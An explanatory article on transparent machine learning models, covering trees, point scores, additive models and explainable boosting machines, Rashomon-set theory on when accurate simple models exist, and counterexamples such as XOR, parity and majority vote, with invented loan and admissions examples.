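# Transparent machine learning models, where they fall short, and how opaque models are augmented with explanations

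## Transparent model classes and how each is read

A machine learning model is a rule, fitted to past examples, that turns inputs into a prediction. It might use a loan application to predict the chance of default, or a hospital record to predict the chance that a patient will die within a month. Some models are short enough to fit on an index card, such as a decision tree with six leaves or a table of points that a nurse can add up at the bedside. Others combine millions of fitted numbers, and nobody can follow them from input to output, even with access to every number.

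Researchers call a model transparent, or inherently interpretable, when a person can see from its form how it reaches a prediction. An opaque model, or black box, is too large or complex for a person to follow, even with full access to it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, also apply "black box" to formulas that a company keeps secret. Secrecy is a separate problem, since a person could follow a simple formula once it was published.

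A developer whose predictions will affect people must either consider only transparent models and accept the accuracy of the best one, or train the most accurate model available and add information that helps people understand its outputs. Adding such information to an opaque model, during or after training, is called augmentation. Information computed from a finished model is usually called a post-hoc explanation.

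A person who reads a transparent model is reading the same thing that computes the prediction. A post-hoc explanation is a separate object that may describe the model badly. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model computes. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, treat post-hoc explanations as approximations for this reason, and Rudin's group argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on transparent models wherever possible. However, Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that explaining a model after the fact does not reduce its predictive performance. It is also the only kind of interpretability that human decision makers have, because the process people use to decide may differ from the one they use to explain.

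### Three senses of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three meanings of model transparency. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Simulatability depends on both the size of the model and the work needed for a single prediction, and a large model may need little work per prediction. For example, a tree with twenty questions on every path has more than a million leaves, but each prediction takes only twenty answers.

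Decomposability is a weaker requirement, under which every input, parameter and calculation must have a meaning that someone can put into words, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" for one node of a tree. This rules out models built on anonymous or heavily processed inputs. The meaning of a weight can also change with the other inputs in the model. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may have a positive or negative weight on vaccination depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

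Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data, but deep neural networks have no such guarantee.

Billa and colleagues benchmarked sixteen transparent methods. They classified trees and symbolic regression under simulatability, linear and additive models under decomposability, and nearest neighbours under algorithmic transparency. They use the last term to mean that the route from input to output can be inspected, whereas Lipton meant that the training can be. The classification is still useful because it helps readers avoid treating "transparent" as one property. For example, many people could explain each curve of an additive model with forty inputs, but few would want to compute its predictions by hand.

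### Linear models and point scores

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ. Logistic regression adapts the same sum to yes/no outcomes by setting it equal to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. Räz (2024) explains in *ML interpretability* that linear models are easy to grasp because the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so knowing how the model behaves at one point is enough to know how it behaves at every other. In a logistic model this holds for the log-odds but not for the probability, which changes less near 0 and 1. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for training its credit models with logistic regression.

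A point score is a linear model with small whole-number weights, usually on yes/no inputs. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnea. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and 2 more if it reaches 40, and loses 6 points for being female. A total above 1 is a positive screen. A woman of 62 with hypertension and a body mass index of 28 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so the doctor would refer her for testing. The doctor can work this out without a computer, and can just as easily see that she would have screened negative without the hypertension.

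Good point scores are hard to produce. The obvious method is to fit a logistic regression and round the weights, but this can discard the combined contribution of many small weights. In an example from Rudin's group, the weights are 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and many similar small ones, and rounding leaves 5, 6 and a row of zeros. Exact methods search over whole-number weights directly, with a penalty for each input used. As of 2021, they could take up to an hour on data sets with thousands of records and tens of inputs, which is slow for a doctor who wants to adjust the constraints and try again.

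### Trees and rule lists, and the search for the best tree

A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no questions. Each path ends in a leaf, and all records that reach the same leaf get the same prediction. A rule list puts its rules in order (if A, predict yes; otherwise, if B, predict no; and so on), and the first rule that applies determines the prediction. A rule set has no order and predicts yes when any of its rules holds. A rule list is a one-sided tree, and writing out the path to each leaf as a rule turns any tree into a list.

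According to Räz, a person understands a linear model through the form of its equation and a tree through the way it divides up the possible inputs. Knowing how a tree behaves in one region doesn't help predict how it behaves in the next. The benefit is that trees can represent combinations, such as a condition that matters only for men over 70 with high blood pressure.

CART and C4.5, the traditional programs for growing trees, work greedily. At each node they choose the split that best separates the outcomes at that point, and they never revise it. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) explain in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that a poor split near the top may take many further splits to correct, which makes the tree larger and less accurate. On Monk 2, a small, classic test problem, CART grew 16 leaves and classified 69.4% of the test cases correctly, while an optimal method classified 73.2%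 correctly with 9 leaves. The difference is usually smaller. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite comparisons that put the average gap at 1 to 2 percentage points, with gaps of up to 10 on some data sets.

Optimal methods start from an explicit target. Hu and colleagues minimize

error + λ × (number of leaves),

where error is the share of training records that the tree gets wrong and λ is the price of a leaf. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than 1% of the records to be worth having. Trying out every tree is hopeless. With only 20 yes/no inputs there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth 4, a figure that Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, use to show the scale of the problem.

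What makes the search feasible is that the best tree is made of best subtrees. Once the first split is fixed, the two halves of the data have nothing more to do with each other. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, write this as a recursion. With a price per leaf in place of their cap on the number of splits, it becomes

best(B, d) = min { leaf(B), min over f of [ best(B₀, d − 1) + best(B₁, d − 1) ] }.

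Here B is a group of records, d is the remaining depth, leaf(B) is the loss from stopping and predicting the majority outcome, and B₀ and B₁ are the records with "no" and "yes" on input f. At d = 0 the program has to stop. The program often reaches the same group by different routes (late payments then debt, or the reverse), so it stores each answer and reuses it.

The other way to reduce the computation is branch and bound, which uses bounds on the objective (the error rate plus λ for each leaf) to rule out trees. Suppose there are 1,000 past loans, 200 of them defaults, and λ = 0.01. A single leaf that predicts "repays" for everyone has an objective of 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21. Splitting on late payments gives 250 borrowers with late payments, of whom 150 defaulted, and 750 without, of whom 50 defaulted. Predicting the majority on each side makes 100 + 50 errors, for an objective of 0.15 + 0.02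 = 0.17. The best tree's objective is therefore at most 0.17. Now the program tries the age of the borrower's accounts as the first split, and establishes that any subtree for the newer accounts adds at least 0.165 to the objective. The older accounts need at least one leaf, which adds at least 0.01. The total is at least 0.175, so the program drops this split without searching for a subtree for the older accounts. Other bounds rule out more trees. For example, Hu and colleagues prove that every branch point in an optimal tree must receive at least 2λ of the records, here 20 loans. When the upper and lower bounds for the whole data set meet, the program has a tree and a proof that no other tree within the depth limit has a lower objective on the training data.

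The proof covers only the questions that the program considered. An input such as income must first be turned into yes/no questions, and each distinct value in the data adds a possible cut-off. Skipping cut-offs saves time but can exclude the best tree. In *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) constructed a data set on which one common shortcut lowered the best achievable training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. Heile and colleagues use the order of the cut-offs to save time. If one cut-off misses the target by 30 errors, any cut-off that moves fewer than 30 records to the other side must miss it too, so the program can skip all of those cut-offs.

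Searching for the best tree is still slow, though it has become faster. Babbar and colleagues search exhaustively near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves, where a greedy choice does little harm. Their method runs over 100 times faster than exact ones with almost no loss. Tu and Fan merge records that are identical on the inputs under consideration, which made an existing exact solver up to 121 times faster. At greater depths, methods that search over all inputs still ran out of time or memory. Tu and Fan's adaptive version returned trees at those depths, but it didn't guarantee that they were the best over all inputs.

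### Additive models and how an EBM learns its curves

A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight of a linear model with a curve:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes/no question is the probability of a yes. The link function g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, usually log-odds for yes/no outcomes. b₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fⱼₖ is a surface for a pair of inputs, which a heat map can display. The classic GAM has no pair terms, so changing one input while holding the rest fixed shifts the score by the same amount for everyone, and a reader can study the curves one at a time. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is linear, and if they consist of a few steps with whole-number heights, it is a point score.

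Statisticians traditionally fitted smooth curves in rotation, each to whatever the others left unexplained, until the curves stopped changing. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, keeps the rotation but builds the curves from small decision trees. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, set out the procedure:

1. Sort the values of each continuous input into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of records, and start every curve at zero in every bin.
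2. Take the first input and grow a shallow tree that may split on that input alone. Its target is the residual, the gap between each record's outcome and the current prediction.
3. Multiply the tree's outputs by a small learning rate, such as 0.01, and add the result to the curve, bin by bin.
4. Recompute the residuals and do the same for the next input.
5. After the last input, return to the first, and continue for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

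If borrowers with debts above 40% of income have an average residual of 0.20 when the debt input's turn comes, the debt curve rises by 0.002 over those bins. The step is deliberately tiny because debt and late payments tend to go together, and with large steps whichever input came first would absorb the effect of both. In ordinary boosting, each tree can combine many inputs, which makes the model unreadable. Here each tree uses only one input, which keeps such combinations out of the model.

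Training adds the trees' outputs to the curves and then discards the trees. Each finished curve is a lookup table with one number per bin. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) explain in *InterpretML* that, to make a prediction, the software looks up one number per term, adds the numbers and applies the inverse of g. Their software package contained the first implementation of the EBM.

Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025) describe how the program adds pair terms in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*. It first fits the single-input curves, then uses a fast screening method to pick the pairs that matter, and retrains with those pairs included. They also warn that part of an effect can be assigned to either a single curve or a pair term without changing any prediction. The curve for one input may therefore look different once the model includes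 pair terms, and it no longer shows that input's whole effect.

### Nearest neighbours and symbolic regression

Nearest-neighbour models score a new case by averaging the outcomes of the k most similar stored cases, so they have no equation to read. If five of the 15 past borrowers most similar to an applicant defaulted, the predicted chance of default is 33%, and a loan officer can look up those 15 files. Some critics object that this explains only one prediction at a time. Billa and colleagues answer that the explanation approximates nothing, since the stored cases fully determine the output. A reader still has to accept the measure of similarity, and with many inputs it may be hard to say why two borrowers count as alike.

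Symbolic regression searches for a formula by combining inputs and constants with operations such as addition, division, logarithm and sine. It produces a series of candidates that trade accuracy against length, and a scoring rule that penalizes complexity then picks one. A domain expert can check a short formula the way a physicist checks an equation. In the benchmark by Billa and colleagues, however, symbolic regression did worse relative to other models on larger data sets, and tripling its time limit on ten of these made almost no difference. Billa and colleagues attribute this to the complexity penalty, which kept the formulas short even when there was enough data to support longer ones.

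### One applicant under four models

The loan applicant in this example and the four models below are invented. Debt payments take up 42% of her income, she has made one late payment in the past two years, and her oldest account is three years old.

| Model | Working for this applicant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −3.0 + 0.04 × 42 + 0.7 × 1 − 0.10 × 3 = −0.92 | 28% chance of default |
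| Point score | Debt above 40%: 2 points. Any late payment: 3. Oldest account under 5 years: 1 | 6 points; the lender refuses at 5 or more |
| Small tree | Any late payment? Yes. Debt above 35%? Yes | A leaf in which 33% defaulted |
| GAM | −2.2 + 0.6 (debt) + 0.5 (late payment) + 0.2 (account age) + 0.1 (debt and late payment together) = −0.8 | 31% chance of default |

The logistic model shows the borrower how much each feature changes her log-odds of default. Her late payment adds 0.7, which doubles the odds, and without it her predicted risk would be 17%. An increase in debt from 5% to 6% also changes the log-odds by the same amount as an increase from 45% to 46%, an assumption she may have reason to doubt.

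She can check the point score in her head. Reducing her debt ratio to 40% would bring her score to 4 and get her the loan, while a longer credit history alone would bring it to 5, which is still a refusal. But the simple scoring loses detail. A debt ratio of 41% adds the same two points as one of 90%, and the total can't be converted to a probability unless the lender supplies a conversion table.

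The tree's prediction can be explained in a sentence: she had a late payment and her debts exceed 35% of her income. Her account age played no part because, in this example, the tree uses it only for borrowers without late payments, splitting them into those with accounts younger than two years (12% defaulted) and the rest (5%). If she had paid on time, she would have landed in the 5% leaf regardless of her debts. The logistic model and the point score need extra terms to represent that kind of dependence.

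The GAM's 0.6 for debt is one point on a curve, and the plot shows the rest. If the curve is flat at zero up to 30% and then climbs, she can see that cutting her debts to 30% removes the 0.6. If the surface for the pair is also zero there, the cut removes its 0.1 too and brings her risk down to 18%. A loan officer can look for faults in the same plots, such as an unexplained dip for accounts that are exactly seven years old. However, reading the GAM means looking at three curves and a heat map rather than the three lines of a point score.

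All of these readings describe the model, and they do not establish what would happen to her actual ability to repay. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, as credit scores measure it, by asking for higher credit limits while keeping their spending the same, and that FICO and Experian both acknowledge that people can manipulate their ratings.

### When size defeats transparency

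Any of these models is easy to read with three inputs. With three thousand, the logistic regression would still be a weighted sum, but nobody could hold it in mind or work through it in reasonable time. Lipton concludes that being a linear model, rule system or decision tree does not by itself make a model interpretable. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to match a neural network's accuracy, which makes the individual weights lose their meaning.

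Räz accepts the observation but draws a milder conclusion. He argues that readability is a matter of degree and falls as models of any class grow, so there is no need to name the size at which a tree stops being readable. He adds that having a thousand inputs to choose from doesn't make a small tree harder to read, because a reader can ignore the inputs it never uses. The same goes for a linear model with mostly zero weights. Greater depth doesn't always make a tree harder to read either. Babbar and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which trees with fewer leaves were easier to interpret, but deep trees did better than shallow ones with the same number of leaves.

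Räz's view seems the better guide, but it makes models harder to compare in practice. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of six and their EBMs to two pair terms. Other researchers may allow larger models, so a claim that transparent models match opaque ones means little without knowing the size of the transparent ones.

### AUC, the usual measure of accuracy

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor measure when one outcome is rare. If 2% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 98% accurate but identifies no defaulters. Many studies therefore report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Lin and colleagues define it equivalently as the fraction of positive/negative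 pairs ranked in the right order, counting a tie as half.

For example, the small tree gave 33% and 12% to two borrowers who defaulted, and 12%, 5% and 5% to three who repaid. Matching each defaulter with each repayer makes six pairs. The first defaulter ranks above all three repayers. The second ranks above two and ties with one, and the tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore 5.5 / 6, or about 0.92.

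AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged, even though a lender who set interest rates from the halved probabilities would lose money. AUC also varies with the cases in the test set. Rudin and colleagues describe a fertility medicine model whose reported AUC was inflated because the sample included many embryos with obvious outcomes.

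## Theory: when an accurate simple model exists and when it cannot

Requiring a model to be transparent need not reduce accuracy, as Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) explain in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They split a fitted model's error into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class being searched. The estimation error is the fitted model's additional error, which arises because a finite set of examples rarely identifies the best model. Restricting the class to transparent models can never lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error, since a smaller class contains fewer models that fit coincidences in the examples.

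For example, suppose the best possible model of loan default misclassifies 20% of borrowers, and the best small tree misclassifies 21%. If fitting to the available records adds 4 percentage points to the complex model's error and 1 point to the tree's, the tree is more accurate, with an error of 22% against 24%. With far more records, both additions would shrink towards zero, and the complex model would be more accurate by about a point. Whether a transparent model is less accurate therefore depends on how much data there is and how close the best simple model comes to the best model of any kind.

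### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that, for many data sets, many different models describe the data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, show the effect in loan data from FICO. Seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network, classified between 70% and 74% of the test cases correctly, but they relied on different inputs. Shuffling the values of one input, the share of available credit in use, raised the logistic regression's loss by 23% but did not change the loss of a two-layer additive model.

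Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

Here L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best tree misclassifies 150 of 1,000 loans and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree with at most 160 errors. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F. If 2,000 out of a million trees qualify, the ratio is 0.2%. For models with continuous weights, volumes replace the counts. The "true" Rashomon set uses the expected loss on new cases, but nobody can compute it from a finite sample.

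### Why many good models suggest a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr start with an artificial case in which the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of the complex models are good, a large enough sample will almost certainly include one. With 100,000 complex models, a sample of 526 is enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the best simple model's training loss is close to the lowest true loss in the complex class. If only 0.1% are good, the sample needs 5,156 models.

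Real Rashomon ratios can be far smaller. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, cite estimates that even large Rashomon sets, with a margin of 5 percentage points, make up about 10⁻³⁷ percent of the class. A random sample would need more than 10³⁹ models to be likely to hit such a set. The ratio alone therefore proves little, and the main argument adds an assumption about where the simple models lie. It runs as follows:

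1. Choose a distance between models. For yes/no predictions, this can be the share of records on which two models disagree.
2. Assume that every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ.
3. Assume that the loss is smooth, so that the losses of two models differ by at most K times their distance. For error rates and the distance in step 1, K is 1. Two models that disagree on 2% of the records have error rates at most 2 points apart.
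4. Fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible inside the Rashomon set, where a ball is everything within δ of some central model. Smoothness makes room for them, because a model whose loss is at least Kδ below the cut-off has its whole ball inside the set.
5. Each ball contains a simple model, and the balls do not overlap. The Rashomon set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls.

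Without step 2, the simple models could all be clustered in one part of the complex class, far from the good models. Without step 3, a simple model could be very close to a good one and still have a much higher loss.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. The best complex model is itself in the Rashomon set, so it too has a simple neighbour, whose loss is at most Kδ above the minimum. If δ is small, an accurate simple model therefore exists whatever the size of the Rashomon set. A large set gives more choice of models, which helps a lender who also wants, for example, a model in which more debt never lowers the predicted risk. If the set has room for wider balls, δ can also be larger, so a coarser class of simple models is enough.

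### How well simple models approximate complex ones

Rudin and colleagues consider the closeness assumption reasonable for trees. Shallow trees can approximate deeper ones, and any collection of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree, though that tree may be much too large to read.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr collect results from approximation theory that show how the size of an accurate model can depend on the number of inputs. Ten constant values are enough to match any function between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 if the region for each value can have any shape, but some of those regions would be too complicated to describe in a few questions. If the regions are a fixed grid of N boxes and the function is reasonably smooth, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. Halving that error takes twice as many boxes with one input and 1,024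 times as many with ten.

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) ask which yes/no rules a decision tree can approximate when the data may follow any distribution. The tree's questions must come from a fixed class that is simple in a technical sense. They prove that every rule falls into one of three cases: trees cannot approximate it to arbitrary accuracy; trees can, but no limit on their depth holds across all distributions; or a single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

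Their example is the rule "this point lies inside the unit circle". A tree that can split only on the vertical coordinate can't approximate this rule, because it can't separate points at the same height. A tree that can split along any straight line can approximate it, but should need more and more splits as the data crowd around the circle. If no data fall in a thin band just outside the circle, a polygon fits inside the band, and a tree that splits along the polygon's sides has a fixed depth. That tree may still be too deep for a person to follow, and the theorem does not cover how to find it from examples.

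### From noisy labels to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes the existence of many good models for a data set to noise, meaning randomness in the outcome that the inputs do not explain. For example, two borrowers with identical records may fare differently because one loses her job. The paper describes four steps that lead from noise to simple models.

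Label noise first raises the variance of the loss. If each label flips with probability ρ, a model's error changes from e to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. The loss on a single record is 0 or 1, so its variance is the error times one minus the error. With 20% noise, a model that was wrong 10% of the time is wrong 26% of the time, and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.192.

Higher variance then makes training results a worse guide to new cases. With probability at least 1 − α, every model in the true Rashomon set satisfies

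true error − training error ≤ (2 / 3n) log(|R| / α) + √( (2σ² / n) log(|R| / α) )

where n is the number of records, |R| is the number of models in that set and σ² is the largest variance among them. With 1,000 records, a million models and α = 0.05, the increase in variance from 0.09 to 0.192 raises the bound from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points. This is a ceiling on the gap and does not predict its size.

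In the third step, the analyst notices the gap by testing on held-out data and switches to a simpler model class. Semenova and Chen's team simulated this on four real data sets. As they added label noise, cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, selected shallower CART trees and boosted models with fewer trees.

Finally, the simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio. Allowing deeper trees increases the number of good models, but it increases the number of bad ones by a larger factor. The proof covers fully grown trees and requires two main conditions. Every leaf of every good tree must classify clearly more records correctly than incorrectly, and there must be enough uninformative inputs that the best tree built from them alone falls outside the Rashomon set. In calculations on 14 data sets, the ratio fell as the depth rose from 1 to 7. An analyst who has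 moved to a simpler class can apply the argument about balls again and may find an even simpler model.

Noise can also leave room for a more varied set of good models when the analyst doesn't change the class. Let e be the lowest training error. The average share of records on which two prediction patterns from the Rashomon set disagree is at most 2(e + θ)(1 − e − θ) + 2θ. With θ = 0.01, this limit is 8% if the best model is wrong 2% of the time, and 40% if it is wrong 25% of the time, as it might be on noisy data. In experiments on 12 data sets with up to 25% of labels flipped, the number of good trees rose on average with the noise. The disagreement among them rose on most data sets but stayed about the same on two, including FICO's. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. They have an upper bound on disagreement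 but no lower bound, so the theory doesn't guarantee that noise makes good models more varied.

The formula for flipped labels also shows a limit of the argument. Noise multiplies the difference between two models' error rates by 1 − 2ρ, so at 20% noise a 5-point advantage shrinks to 3 points. This makes the benefit of a complex model harder to detect with a given number of records, but it would still show with enough records.

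### Breiman's Occam dilemma and Rudin's reply

In 2001, Breiman argued that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods, and called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman's own Rashomon effect removes the dilemma when there is enough noise to produce many good models and the class of simple models represents the complex class well enough.

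Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between interpretability and accuracy because his simple models were linear models and CART trees. The risk that an offender will commit another crime falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line cannot represent but a generalized additive model (GAM) can. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin thinks the B reflected CART, whose greedy search may miss an accurate tree, and that Breiman lacked the computing power to search for a better one.

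Bruce Hoadley, a contemporary of Breiman who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had already reported evidence against Breiman's view. He found that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed the same on test data, and that his additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm for noisy tabular data, a claim that benchmarks can test.

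Rudin does not extend the claim to problems with little noise. An image of a chair always has the same correct label, so an image classifier can keep gaining accuracy from detail that would be useless in predicting loan defaults. She puts language in the same category, and complex neural networks dominate both fields. Low noise removes one reason to expect an accurate simple model, but it doesn't rule one out. Whether one exists then depends on how well the simple class can approximate the right answer. Two small problems without any noise show how much transparent classes differ in this ability.

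### XOR and parity, where additive models fail

Suppose an alarm should sound when exactly one of two switches is on. This rule is the exclusive or, or XOR. Let the four combinations of switches be equally common. An additive model gives each combination a score in log-odds, s(x₁, x₂) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂). Whatever the two curves are,

s(0,1) + s(1,0) = s(0,0) + s(1,1)

because both sides contain b₀ twice and every value of each curve once. The alarm should sound in the two cases on the left and stay silent in the two on the right. A good model would make the left side high and the right side low, but they are always equal.

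Such models are usually fitted to minimize log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Let m be the score when the alarm should sound, and minus the score when it should not. The loss is then log(1 + e^(−m)), and by the equation above, the four values of m add up to zero. The loss is a convex function of m, so its average over the four cases is at least log 2, its value at the average m of zero. The average loss equals log 2 only if every m is zero. The best additive model therefore predicts a probability of 1/2 for every combination, and its AUC is 0.5.

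The result depends on using log loss. A score that counts the switches that are on, with an alarm at one or more, is also additive, and it gets three of the four combinations right.

Adding a single pair term fixes the problem. If the term adds a large number when the switches differ and subtracts the same number when they match, the predicted probabilities come close to 1 and 0. A tree with four leaves predicts every case exactly, but a greedy program may fail to find it. After a first split on either switch, the alarm should still sound in half the cases on each side, so neither split looks useful.

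Pair terms are not enough either when there are three switches and the alarm sounds if an odd number of them are on, a rule known as parity. Every single-input or pair term leaves out at least one switch. The eight combinations can be grouped into pairs that differ only in that switch. The term adds the same amount to both scores in a pair, but the alarm should sound in one case and not in the other, so the two contributions to the sum of the m values cancel. The sum is zero again, and the best model still predicts 1/2 everywhere. The same proof applies to the parity of k inputs and any additive model whose terms each use fewer than k of them. Trees can represent parity, but they must test every switch on every path, which takes 2ᵏ leaves, or eight for three switches and 1,024 for ten.

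Adding noise doesn't help the additive model. If 20% of the labels in the two-switch problem flip at random, it still predicts 1/2 everywhere, while the four-leaf tree is right 80% of the time. Noise therefore cannot make up for failing to meet Rudin's other condition, but better inputs can. If one input is whether an odd number of switches are on, a one-question tree solves the problem.

### Majority vote, where trees fail

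Suppose the right answer is the majority value of 11 yes/no inputs. A point score gets this exactly right by giving one point for each yes and predicting yes at 6 points or more, but a decision tree needs at least 924 leaves to always be right.

The proof starts with the 462 inputs that have exactly six yeses. Each must end at a leaf that predicts yes, and the path to that leaf must check all six yeses. If it skipped one, changing that answer to no would leave only five yeses, but the input would reach the same leaf and the tree would wrongly predict yes. Each leaf therefore determines which six answers were yes, so two of these inputs can't share a leaf, and the tree needs at least 462 leaves that predict yes. By the same reasoning, the 462 inputs with exactly six noes require another 462 leaves that predict no. A tree that checks the answers in order and stops as soon as six agree has exactly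 924 leaves, so 924 is the minimum.

The bound applies only to trees that never make a mistake. If all combinations of answers are equally common, a 20-leaf tree that takes the majority of the first five inputs is right 75% of the time. Using the first seven inputs raises this to 81% but takes 70 leaves. Accuracy improves slowly as the tree grows, and a tree with 70 leaves is already hard to read.

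| Problem | GAM without pair terms | GAM with pair terms | Smallest exact tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs | Predicts 1/2 everywhere | Correct | 4 leaves |
| Parity of three inputs | Predicts 1/2 everywhere | Predicts 1/2 everywhere | 8 leaves |
| Majority of eleven inputs | Correct | Correct | 924 leaves |

The classes thus fail on different problems, so a point score may do well on a data set where a small tree does badly, and vice versa. An analyst who has tried only one transparent class has little basis for concluding that the problem needs an opaque model.

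### The cost of finding a simple model

Even when an accurate simple model exists, finding it can be slow. Heile and colleagues note that finding a single optimal decision tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. According to Semenova, Rudin and Parr, finding optimal rule lists and linear models with whole-number weights can also be NP-hard, and some kinds of model have no polynomial-time method guaranteed to come close to the optimum. Requiring a simple model can itself make learning harder. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a case in which learning a short logical formula that explains the data is intractable, but learning a longer one is tractable.

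These are worst-case results, and real data sets are often easier. Rudin and colleagues report a seven-leaf tree for the FICO data that took 8.1 seconds to find and classified about 72% of cases correctly, similar to the opaque models. Listing the whole Rashomon set of trees takes much more time and memory, and in exact methods both grow exponentially with the number of inputs and the permitted depth. PRAXIS, a method by Heile and colleagues, reduces the work by using a fast program to complete the tree below each split and dropping the split if the completed tree is too poor. It can miss a good tree when the fast program does badly, but in tests it regularly recovered almost the whole set. Its running time per tree grows only polynomially.

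Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest trying several standard algorithms on a data set before starting a long search for a simple model. If the algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and the search is more likely to succeed. Similar performance is only a hint, because on a parity problem with many inputs and few records, all the algorithms might miss the pattern and do equally badly.

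### Whether simplification also costs equity

People often want simple models partly because they are easier to check for unfairness. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue that simplification can itself be unfair. In their setting, an institution ranks applicants and admits those at the top. An applicant's true value depends on their features and not on their group, but members of a disadvantaged group, D, are less likely to have the features that go with high values. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells, each of which fixes the values of some features and ignores the rest, like a leaf of a decision tree. The rule then gives everyone in a cell the average true value of the applicants in it.

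Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every such rule that lumps together applicants of different value can be improved in two respects at once. Some more complex rule admits applicants of at least as high average value, and at least as large a share from group D, however many places there are. For some number of places, it does strictly better on both. An invented college shows how this works:

| Grades | Essay | True value | Advantaged applicants (A) | Disadvantaged applicants (D) |
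|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| High | Weak | 6 | 30 | 20 |
| Low | Strong | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Low | Weak | 1 | 10 | 40 |

The college has 130 places and ignores essays. It admits all 100 applicants with high grades and fills the other 30 places at random from those with low grades. The average value of those admitted is 6.85, and on average 51 of them come from group D. If the college instead gives the last 30 places to the group D applicants with low grades and strong essays, the average value rises to 7.31 and the number from group D to 60.

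The improvement in this example requires the college to consider group membership. If it read the essays of everyone with low grades and picked 30 strong ones at random, the average value would still be 7.31, but the expected number from group D would fall to 48. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow the use of group membership because it may be needed to repair the harm that simplification does. Where the law forbids using it, the college may not be able to adopt the better rule.

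Their second theorem concerns incentives. Among the college's applicants with low grades, the average value is 3.67 in group A and 2.71 in group D. A college that ignores essays could raise the value of its intake by favouring group A. If it used both grades and essays, it would have no reason to do so, because applicants with the same grades and essay have the same value whatever their group.

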